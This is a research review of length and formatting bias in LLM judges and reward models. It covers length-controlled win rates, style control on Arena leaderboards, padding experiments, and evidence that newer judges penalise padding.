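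Correcting for length creates a new way to game the win rate. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, and a plain regression attributed the losses to their length. It therefore predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To limit this, the published method penalizes large values of the length coefficient *φ*, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

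Simpler corrections did less well overall. One averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. It had a gameability of 15% and a correlation of 0.95 with the Arena, but the truncation trick raised the corrected win rate by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It also had a gameability of 15%, with a correlation of 0.96, and truncation raised the corrected win rate least, by 3.6 points.

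### What the correction leaves in place

The correction adjusts a ranking after the judge has given its verdicts. It does not change the judge, so anyone who uses the individual verdicts as a training signal still gets the full bias. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their regression could help there too, but did not try it.

The corrected rate has become a target for developers. Zhao and colleagues used it as the main measure for a training method that raised Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 51.7%. Their method also divides by answer length during training to discourage wordiness. Developers who optimize for the corrected rate gain less from padding answers, but they can still gain from any other trait that makes the judge more likely to pick an answer.

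That limitation follows from using length as the only feature. An answer that sounds more thorough than another of the same length keeps its full advantage in the corrected rate. Opposite effects can also cancel. If a judge rewards elaboration and penalises repetition equally, and a model's longer answers contain about as much of each, *φ* will be close to zero and the regression will barely change the win rate, even though both effects still affect individual verdicts.

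The correction can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose two models are asked why ice floats, and one writes longer answers because it explains more, such as the open lattice of ice. People and the judge both prefer these answers 61% of the time. The regression captures only that the model wins more often when it writes more, so it can attribute the whole advantage to length and report 50%. The model keeps credit for its quality only to the extent that it also wins when the two answers are about equally long.

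Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want a comparison at equal length. For some questions, users would have little reason to want that. If a complete answer takes 300 words, the corrected rate may not penalize a model for giving an incomplete answer of 100 words.

### Comparing answers of equal length instead

Hu and colleagues take this objection further. They found that GPT-4's longer answers contained more information, by their measure of information mass. If length affects verdicts mainly through information, a regression that subtracts the effect of length also subtracts some of the credit answers earn for information readers want.

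Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the comparison before the judge sees it. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The benchmark compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range, so a 350-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words. In one published case, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long answer, while people preferred the shorter reference. When the reference was of similar length, GPT-4 and people agreed.

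Hu and colleagues then had people and GPT-4 judge three kinds of GPT-4 answers, first against AlpacaEval's ordinary references and then against references of matched length:

| Answers written with a request for | People, ordinary references | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
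| Detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Rich, relevant and logical detail | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rates differ from people's votes by 7 to 24 points, while GPT-4 and people differ by only about one point when the reference answers are matched for length. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

The people in the second column voted on answers of unequal length, whereas the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length, so it is fairer to compare that rate with people's votes on matched answers. The gaps are then 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, much smaller but still larger than AdapAlpaca's. The length-controlled rate is also nearly five points lower for rich, relevant detail than for plain detail, although people preferred the rich detail in both settings. We would expect this reversal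 if the correction had removed some real quality.

GPT-4 gave the concise answers a raw win rate five points higher than people did, so on these answers, at least, people disliked brevity more than the judge did. This is surprising, because a judge with a stronger preference for length than people have should give concise answers a lower win rate.

AdapAlpaca can also show how much of an apparent improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tends to make models wordier. At 70 billion parameters, average length rose from 184 to 267 words, and the win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the gain in points remained when lengths were matched, but the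 two benchmarks have different starting rates, and on the log-odds scale used in the regression only about half to two thirds of the gain remained.

Matching also has weaknesses. A band of 200 words is wide, especially at the short end, where a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. This may be why the concise answers still lost about 70% of their matched comparisons. A 900-word reference on a simple question will probably contain padding, which makes it easy to beat for a model that also writes too much. GPT-4, which was also the judge, wrote the references to a set length, so they may differ in quality.

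### Adding formatting to the regression

Longer answers often have more headings, lists and bold text. *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group LMSYS, extended the regression to these features for the group's Chatbot Arena. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds four terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. All models share the same style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

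Length also enters in a different form:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

followed by normalisation. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, and an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two differences alike, since both are 20 tokens.

In the August 2024 votes, which were cast by humans rather than LLM judges, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

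LMSYS also fitted the regression without some of the features. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

Controlling for length alone can miss much of the effect of style. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with the length control alone and to 18th with both. LMSYS warns that style control can remove credit for real quality, since an answer that works through its reasoning may be both longer and more often correct.

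Li and colleagues brought style control to an LLM judge in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4, in both orders. When Li and colleagues told three models to explain things in as much detail as possible, all three gained under the ordinary scoring and lost under style control:

| Model | Ordinary scoring: normal / detailed answers | Style control: normal / detailed answers |
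|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 / 80.0 | 75.5 / 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 / 53.5 | 41.7 / 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.1 / 25.6 | 33.2 / 28.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by changing length or formatting. The table supports this for models that write more. But the detailed answers scored lower than the normal ones for all three models, so either the extra detail made the answers worse or the correction was too large. If the correction was too large, a model could raise its score by writing less, but they did not test a prompt for shorter answers.

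Style control brought Arena-Hard-Auto closer to human votes. When Li and colleagues applied it to both Arena-Hard-Auto and the Arena's ranking, the rank correlation between them was 98.6%, compared with 94.9% when only the Arena used it. The correlation between a model's score and its average answer length fell from 0.36 to 0.19. Some correlation should remain if better models also tend to write longer answers.

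### How leaderboards handle length in 2026

The Arena, now a company called Arena, still uses style control. Its *FAQ* explains that its ratings extend the Bradley-Terry model for this purpose, and the company published the code as *Arena-Rank* under its previous name, LMArena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that in August 2025 the company returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes about web-search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat and it wanted to study the difference. No later entry up to October 2026 drops style control from the other rankings.

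The regression now also covers biases unrelated to style. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena began to include votes from conversations where a user chatted with one model and then received answers from two. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each effect.

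Other leaderboards use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on human votes that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists style control as a feature of the second version of Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

Fitting length coefficients for successive judges to the same answers would directly test whether newer judges care less about length. A change from a positive to a negative coefficient would mean that judges had switched from rewarding length to penalising it. The coefficients that Arena has published all come from human votes, and they barely changed between August 2024, when the estimate was 0.249, and April 2025, when Chen and colleagues estimated 0.238. Dubois and colleagues and Li and colleagues report corrected scores for LLM judges but no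 length coefficients, and neither Arena nor SourcePulse gives any for newer judges. The estimates for judges in the GPT-4 family are at least 0.5 to 0.9 for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and 0.163 for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, but they cannot show a trend because they come from different answers and use different scales.

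## Are larger judges, and judges that reason first, less swayed by length?

In the 2023 padded-list test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker judges. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). The gap is too large to be chance, but the exact rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 73 to 98% for the weaker judges and 2 to 27% for GPT-4. All three judges declared a tie between identical answers, so they did not choose padded answers merely because they always named a winner.

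This was the first sign that capability might reduce length bias. But the three models differed in size, training data and much else, so the test could not show which difference mattered.

### Two early benchmarks

Other results from 2023 pointed the opposite way. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models judge pairs of one another's answers to 50 questions. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, each judge saw every pair in both orders. The length score is the share of choices that went to the longer answer, so 0.5 means no overall preference. Averaging the published scores by size group gives:

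| Parameters | Judges | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | GPT-4, ChatGPT, InstructGPT | 0.62 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 40 to 70 billion | Llama 2, LLaMA, Cohere, Falcon | 0.56 | 0.42–0.62 |
| 12 to 13 billion | Alpaca, Vicuna, OpenAssistant | 0.50 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 7 billion | Mistral, OLMo, Baize, Koala, WizardLM, MPT | 0.53 | 0.38–0.63 |

Koo and colleagues concluded that length affected the larger judges more. People who judged a sample of pairs chose the longer answer 52% of the time, closer to the small models' rate than to the large models' rate.

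The small judges' scores are poor evidence of robustness, however. Baize picked whichever answer came second in 95% of pairs. When the two answers are shown in both orders, such a judge picks each one once, so it picks the longer one half the time even if it would otherwise favour length. GPT-4's choice depended on the order in only 23% of pairs. If we subtract each judge's order-dependent pairs and assume that nearly all verdicts were valid, GPT-4 chose the longer answer in about 58% of the remaining pairs, ChatGPT in 72% and InstructGPT in 76%. So among the largest models, the most capable one favoured longer answers least.

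CoBBLEr also used natural answers, and the longer ones may have been better. Koo and colleagues doubt that quality explains much, because all the models' answers were about equally similar to reference answers. But similarity is a crude measure of quality, and another of their results makes it more plausible that quality explains the preference for longer answers. When GPT-4 preferred a large model's answer, that answer was the longer of the two 71% of the time, compared with 46% when it preferred a small model's answer. A judge with a simple preference for length should have favoured longer answers from both.

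The CALM benchmark of Ye and colleagues controls quality better, because it pads the worse of two existing answers. The excess in the last column is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate, as before:

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.021 |
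| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.952 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.110 |

GPT-4o was clearly more robust than the two older OpenAI models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo differed by only 1.5 points in robustness, which could easily be chance with 500 pairs, even though the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on padded lists was huge. One likely reason is that a padded list is compared with its own original, while CALM's padded answer is compared with a better one, and even a weak judge may notice the difference in quality. The exact figures also depend on the set-up, since Lukassen and colleagues later measured an excess of 0.16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on CALM's pairs.

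Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of padding. Robustness fell as the answers got longer, but some judges were biased against very long answers, while others favored answers more as their length increased.

### A small judge against larger ones

Yang and colleagues added the same generic, harmless text to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs that tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instruction. The verbosity bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. They call this an association between capability and lower bias and make no claim about its cause.

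That caution seems right to me only in part: the data are too thin even for a clear association with size.

The models at the two ends of the comparison come from different families, so they differ in more than size. Comparing the Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters would have come closer to isolating the effect of size, but Yang and colleagues give no padding scores for them.

Qwen3-1.7B was also a very poor judge, no better than a coin toss. It was right on 46.3% of the pairs (95% interval 41.6 to 51.1%). Almost any change to the prompt may alter such a judge's verdict, and swapping the two answers changed 32% of its verdicts. The padding score is well above 32%, so part of it probably does reflect the padding, but we can't tell how much without a test that gives the judge the same prompt twice.

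More accurate judges also changed fewer verdicts when the order of the responses changed (correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges). The lower padding scores may therefore be part of a general gain in reliability. Newer releases were not clearly more reliable. Changing the order changed 11.7 to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, and the latest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

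Using one string for every answer gives all judges the same padding, but it may make the padding easy to recognise. When Ye and colleagues asked models to look for possible biases in judging prompts, GPT-4 Turbo identified verbosity in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of them. A judge that discounts a stock phrase could still favour padding written to fit the answer.

### Eighteen judges on the same pairs

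Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 generative judges and seven classifier reward models on a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, keeping the rest of the content as close to the original as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the better answer was still better, and 291 of 500 pairs passed. Two human annotators examined 16 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in all 16.

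The measure is the bias sensitivity rate, or BSR:

BSR = verdicts that were right before the rewriting and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it.

By counting only verdicts that were right at first, Zhou and colleagues try to separate bias from a general lack of judging skill. This works only partly, because an unreliable judge also loses right verdicts by chance. A judge that tossed a coin would be right half the time, and half of those verdicts would be wrong on the next toss. Its BSR would be 50%, although length had no effect. More generally, a judge that drew every verdict afresh with accuracy *a* would have a BSR of 1 − *a*. Real judges repeat themselves more than this, so 1 − *a* is the most that chance alone should produce:

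| Generative judge | Accuracy before rewriting | BSR for length | Most that chance should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 84.9% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% | 11.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is at least 32 points above what chance should produce, so length or something else in the rewriting strongly affected its verdicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, chance could explain the whole rate. This is better evidence of a decline than the LLMBar scores, because the difference remains even after a generous allowance for unreliable verdicts.

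But the decline does not follow accuracy closely. The most accurate judge in the table, o4-mini, lost almost a third of its correct verdicts, more than twice the share that Kimi K2 lost. The newer Qwen3-8B did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, and the five-point difference between them could be due to chance.

Judges of the same size can also differ widely. Five of the classifier reward models build on Llama 3.1 8B, and their BSR for length ranges from 15.5 to 38.2%. The two at the extremes were almost equally accurate before the rewriting, at 84.2 and 84.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the more robust model's lower rate to its larger and better-curated training data. Among the four generative judges trained specifically for judging, the largest, Auto-J (13 billion parameters), had the highest rate, at 73.8%, and Selene (8 billion) had the lowest, at 23.9%. These differences in training are large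 enough to hide or mimic an effect of size in any comparison across model families.

### Size after training against bias

Zhou and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The BSR, now averaged over all applicable biases, fell noticeably as generative judges got larger. For classifier reward models, it was low at every size and changed little.

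Zhou and colleagues had trained all of these judges against bias, however. The training pairs included worse answers with features such as extra length or a confident tone, and the judge learned to reject them. The result therefore shows how well models of different sizes learn to reject such answers, but it doesn't show how size affects a judge without this training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of length. The training had a large effect. At 7 billion parameters, the generative judge's average BSR was 20.7% without the bias examples and 10.8% with them.

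Part of this improvement may come from the judge learning to penalise the features rather than ignore them. In the pairs for length and several other features, the rewriting always favours the worse answer, so a judge can do well by treating the feature as a sign of poor quality. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 61.4% to 77.4% on the altered pairs and from 71.8% to 72.1% on the original pairs. If it had learned to ignore the features, we would expect it to do about equally well on both after training.

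### Switching reasoning on and off

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps generative judges resist bias, but their length results are mixed. Kimi K2, which they do not list among the reasoning models, had a lower BSR than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. These models come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides reasoning.

A cleaner test is to compare one model with and without reasoning, so that differences in size and training cannot explain a difference in verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3 4B, which can work in both modes with the same parameters, and they used the same prompts in each. They took pairs with verifiable answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and had another model lengthen the rejected answer. The average score was 83.48 with reasoning and 73.86 without it.

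Reasoning also made the judge much more accurate on ordinary pairs, which complicates the result:

| Category and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat, lengthened pairs | 59.45 | 71.89 | 12.44 |
| Difficult chat, ordinary accuracy | 60.09 | 78.78 | 18.69 |
| Reasoning tasks, lengthened pairs | 88.28 | 95.06 | 6.78 |
| Reasoning tasks, ordinary accuracy | 77.06 | 96.08 | 19.02 |

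Jayarao and colleagues mostly call the score on lengthened pairs consistency, but they also call it accuracy. If it is accuracy, reasoning helped less on lengthened pairs than on ordinary ones, and better judging in general could explain the whole gain. This comparison is rough, because the lengthened pairs are only a subset of the benchmark. If the score is consistency, it needs a baseline showing how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. The judge without reasoning ran at a slightly higher temperature, which makes output more random, so it may have changed more verdicts by chance. Badly formatted verdicts are unlikely to explain the gain, since they made up less than 1% of verdicts in both modes when Jayarao and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy.

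The benefit of reasoning may also depend on the judge's size. On difficult chat pairs, reasoning raised ordinary accuracy by 2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 14 at 1.7 billion and 19 at 4 billion. The smallest model stayed below 50% even with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues ran the length test only on the 4-billion-parameter model, so reasoning might help a larger judge more, or only a little if that judge is already hard to sway with length.

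A second comparison within one model suggests that the kind of reasoning matters. Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B either to give only a verdict or to imitate another model's reasoning, then gave every version the same further training. The version that began with only verdicts had an average BSR of 14.3%. The average was 10.8% for the version that imitated GPT-4o, 12.1% for the one that imitated DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for the one that imitated Gemini 2.0 Flash, so imitating Gemini made almost no difference.

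Asking a judge to reason can make it more swayed by length. In Soumik's test, telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the answers step by step moved them towards the longer answer, although the cause is uncertain because of faulty expansions in the test.

Jayarao and colleagues lengthened only the rejected answer, so their test also cannot show whether reasoning made the judge ignore padding or penalise it.

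## Do newer judges ignore padding or penalise it?

An experimenter must pad the better answer as well as the worse one to tell whether a judge ignores padding or penalises it. Lukassen and colleagues did this in October 2026 with two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. All five newer judges penalised padding, choosing the better answer in 10 to 19 fewer cases out of 100 when it was padded.

### Padding each answer in turn

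The test used CALM's 500 pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote them from a prompt asking for two answers of about equal length, one less clear than the other. Some of the wording is odd. In a pair about the price of a pen, the better answer works out the price in plain sentences, while the worse one says "boom" and calls the reader "dude". In another pair, the worse answer describes a longer walk as an "elongated duration of ambulation".

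CALM already included padded versions of the worse answers. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad the better answers under the same instruction, which also prohibited changing the style. The plain answer about the pen grew from 41 words to 79.

The better answer came first in half of the pairs. The judge prompt asked for a short comparison and then a verdict, with no option of a tie. It listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and told the judge not to let answer length influence the evaluation.

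The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts with its 95% interval. An excess counts as a bias only if its whole interval is above 5. The excess includes changes in either direction, so the table also gives the shift, which is the change in the number of verdicts for the padded answer. A positive shift means that padding helped that answer.

| Judge | Excess, padding on worse answer | Shift | Excess, padding on better answer | Shift |
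|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 (12 to 19) | +13 | 7 (4 to 10) | +9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 (0 to 3) | +2 | 4 (2 to 6) | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 (1 to 5) | −4 | 19 (15 to 22) | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 (0 to 3) | −1 | 14 (11 to 17) | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 (0 to 3) | −2 | 13 (10 to 16) | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 (−1 to 1) | −1 | 10 (7 to 13) | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 (−1 to 2) | −1 | 17 (14 to 21) | −18 |

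GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answer in both tests, but the effect is large enough to count as a bias only when the worse answer was padded. The five judges from 2026 show a bias only when the better answer was padded, and that bias is against the padded answer. In that test, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 20 verdicts in 100, and its shift of −19 means that nearly all of those changes went against the padded answer. GPT-4o comes closest to ignoring padding, with small shifts in opposite directions in the two tests.

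The effect of padding seems to reverse gradually across the three OpenAI models. When the better answer is padded, the shift goes from +9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −4 for GPT-4o and −19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The cause is unclear because the models differ in several ways.

Among the 2026 judges, the penalty for padding doesn't consistently rise or fall with capability. On CALM's other, harder set of questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were the most accurate, at 80% each, and their excesses for padding are 14 and 13. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 both reached 72%, with excesses of 10 and 17. Hidden reasoning makes no visible difference either. The two judges that used it, at low effort, have excesses of 19 and 13, while the other three range from 10 to 17. Five judges are too few to rule out a modest relation between capability and the penalty, but the penalty seems more likely to come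 from a change in how developers train models than from better judgment.

Not every model from 2026 penalises padding, either. The same study tested eight typed decision models, which write no text. Padding the better answer biased three of them against that answer. Another, Clef Flash, favoured the padded answer in both tests, with an excess of 10 when the padded answer was the worse one.

Two of these models, Clef and Perplexity Decider, build on Qwen3.8-27B. Their shifts are −6 and −1, compared with −10 for Qwen itself. The additional training may have weakened the penalty. It may also matter that they don't write a comparison, because a judge that has to describe both answers before its verdict has more chances to detect repetition.

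### What padding only the worse answer hides

The share of verdicts for the better answer shows how misleading CALM's original test, with padding only on the worse answer, can be:

| Judge | Original pair | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
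| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

The newer judges rarely chose the worse answer even before it was padded, so a penalty for padding it could change few verdicts. This makes it look, from the first two columns alone, as if padding no longer affects these judges or even makes them slightly more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the worse answer in about 6 of 100 original pairs. Padding that answer removed about 4 of those 6 verdicts, yet the excess was only 3. When the better answer was padded instead, the same penalty could change any of the other 94 verdicts.

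By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was the longer one. A benchmark that padded only the better answers would therefore not have revealed the model's preference for padding.

Zhou and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues also lengthened only the worse answer in their tests of larger and reasoning judges, so those tests can't distinguish ignoring padding from penalising it either. Some judges may have penalised length before 2026, since Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer in Soumik's test.

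### Is the penalty a bias?

The best argument for the newer judges is that padding may have made the better answer worse. That answer was labelled better mainly because it was clearer, and the prompt that produced it defined clarity partly as concise language. Padding removes some of that advantage, but Lukassen and colleagues kept the original labels. If padding makes 15 of 100 better answers less clear than the answers they are compared with, a perfect judge should change those 15 verdicts.

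A judge that follows the instruction to ignore length can still mark an answer down for repeating itself. The six factors in the judge prompt don't include clarity or concision, though, and two of them, depth and level of detail, should, if anything, favour a longer text. But the list is open-ended, and a judge could reasonably count repetition under helpfulness or relevance.

The penalty is harder to defend in a pair like the one about the pen. The padded text still explains the calculation in order and gives the right price, while the other text gives the same price in slang. A reader who wanted a clear explanation might find the padded text tiresome and still prefer it. If a judge switches to the slang version, the penalty for padding outweighs the difference in clarity that the pair was meant to test.

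The newer judges tend to change their verdicts on the same pairs. After the better answer was padded, one 2026 judge switched in 46% of the cases where another had switched, and in 10% of the cases where the other had kept its verdict. The overlap doesn't show whether this happened because GPT-4-Turbo's padding spoiled some answers and left others readable, or because the judges share a bias that changes their verdicts only when the two answers are close in quality. Either could explain it.

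Some of the penalty may be for a change of tone. The padded answer about the pen had a firmer conclusion, but it also gained phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply". Judges in the same study also reacted to changes of tone.

The experiment shows that the newer judges do not ignore padding, but not how much of their penalty is unjustified. Human verdicts on the padded pairs would help most in working that out, but Lukassen and colleagues collected none. CALM's earlier checks cannot replace them, because the padded versions of the better answers did not exist at the time. Suppose padding changes 15 of a judge's 100 verdicts. If it also changed careful readers' verdicts on those 15 pairs, the judge would be right to penalise it. If it changed the readers' verdicts on only 3 of them, the other 12 changes would be bias.

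### Newer reward models can prefer a short wrong answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested classifier reward models on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, where correctness gives a firmer standard for judging answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words.

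Each of five reward models scored the solutions. The table shows how often the correct one scored higher than the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
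| Allen AI, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long. Its 83.7% when the correct answer was longer therefore reflects a preference for length rather than mathematical skill. Fein and colleagues did not test lengthened incorrect answers, where the same preference would have lowered its score. The four newer models show the opposite pattern. When the correct answer was lengthened, the Allen AI model scored the wrong answer higher in nearly 44% of cases.

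This penalty is harder to justify than the one in the padding experiment. A judge may reasonably prefer the clearer of two correct answers, but it shouldn't prefer a wrong solution because the right one is long. The rewriting prompt also asked for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so the added text was elaboration rather than plain padding, and some of it may have been useful. Some of the penalty may still be justified, because a small model wrote the long versions and a mistake in the added steps would deserve a lower score.

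Fein and colleagues tried to remove the effect, and their results suggest that such mistakes explain little of it. They took a reward model's internal representation of each answer from just before the model computes the score. They averaged these representations separately over long correct answers and short correct answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of every answer's representation that lay along this direction and recomputed the scores.

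For the Allen AI model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was long and barely changed when it was short. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Scattered mistakes in individual solutions would be difficult to cancel with one direction shared by all answers. Skywork's Llama model gained only about two points. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly chance, as we would expect if length had determined its choices.

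The likely cause is training. Developers of the newer reward models selected their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, which Fein and colleagues think can overcorrect. Size doesn't seem to help. The two Qwen-based Skywork models come from the same training process. The larger one is more accurate on both kinds of pairs, but its accuracy drops slightly more when the correct answer is long. The accuracy of Skywork's Llama model, also with 8 billion parameters, drops only about half as much, so the choice of base model mattered more here than the number of parameters.

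The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. The same Llama-based Skywork model that penalises long correct solutions in maths tends to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. Its scores there had a rank correlation of 0.267 with answer length, compared with 0.611 for DeBERTa. The two findings are compatible if longer answers on RewardBench 2 are often better, or if the penalty applies mainly to maths problems with short solutions.

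Length bias may also do less harm in practice than the constructed pairs suggest. Fein and colleagues had a model write 64 answers to each of a new set of GSM8K questions and used the reward models to pick the highest-scoring one. Removing the length direction brought the correlation between length and score close to zero, but raised the share of picked answers that were correct only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Natural attempts at the same problem probably differ much less in length than the constructed pairs, in which the rewritten solution is almost three times as long as the original.

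### Judges of spoken answers still preferred longer ones in 2025

Two studies of audio models suggest the opposite. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted written conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and had audio models choose the better answer. To test for length bias, they used pairs that people had rated as ties, where one answer's transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every audio model preferred the longer answer (p < 0.01).

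Ties control for quality better than the full set of natural pairs, since people saw no clear winner in them, but the control is imperfect because people read the answers while the models heard them. The bias did little damage to rankings. GPT-4o's audio version ranked the systems almost as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Manakul and colleagues say this is because ties made up only about a fifth of their data and the preference for length did not favour particular systems.

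Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, compared audio judges with people on spoken conversations of several turns. They measured how often each chose the longer answer and subtracted how often each chose the shorter one:

| Evaluator | Chose the longer answer (95% interval) | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6 to 59.3) | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2 to 59.0) | 14.2 points |
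| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1 to 53.9) | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7 to 60.6) | 17.3 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue long answers more than people do, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o Realtime's preference for longer answers is close to people's, and the interval for Qwen-Omni-Turbo overlaps the human interval considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred longer answers much less than people did, and it also agreed with people most often overall. If human preferences were the standard for length, Gemini would have a mild bias towards shorter answers.

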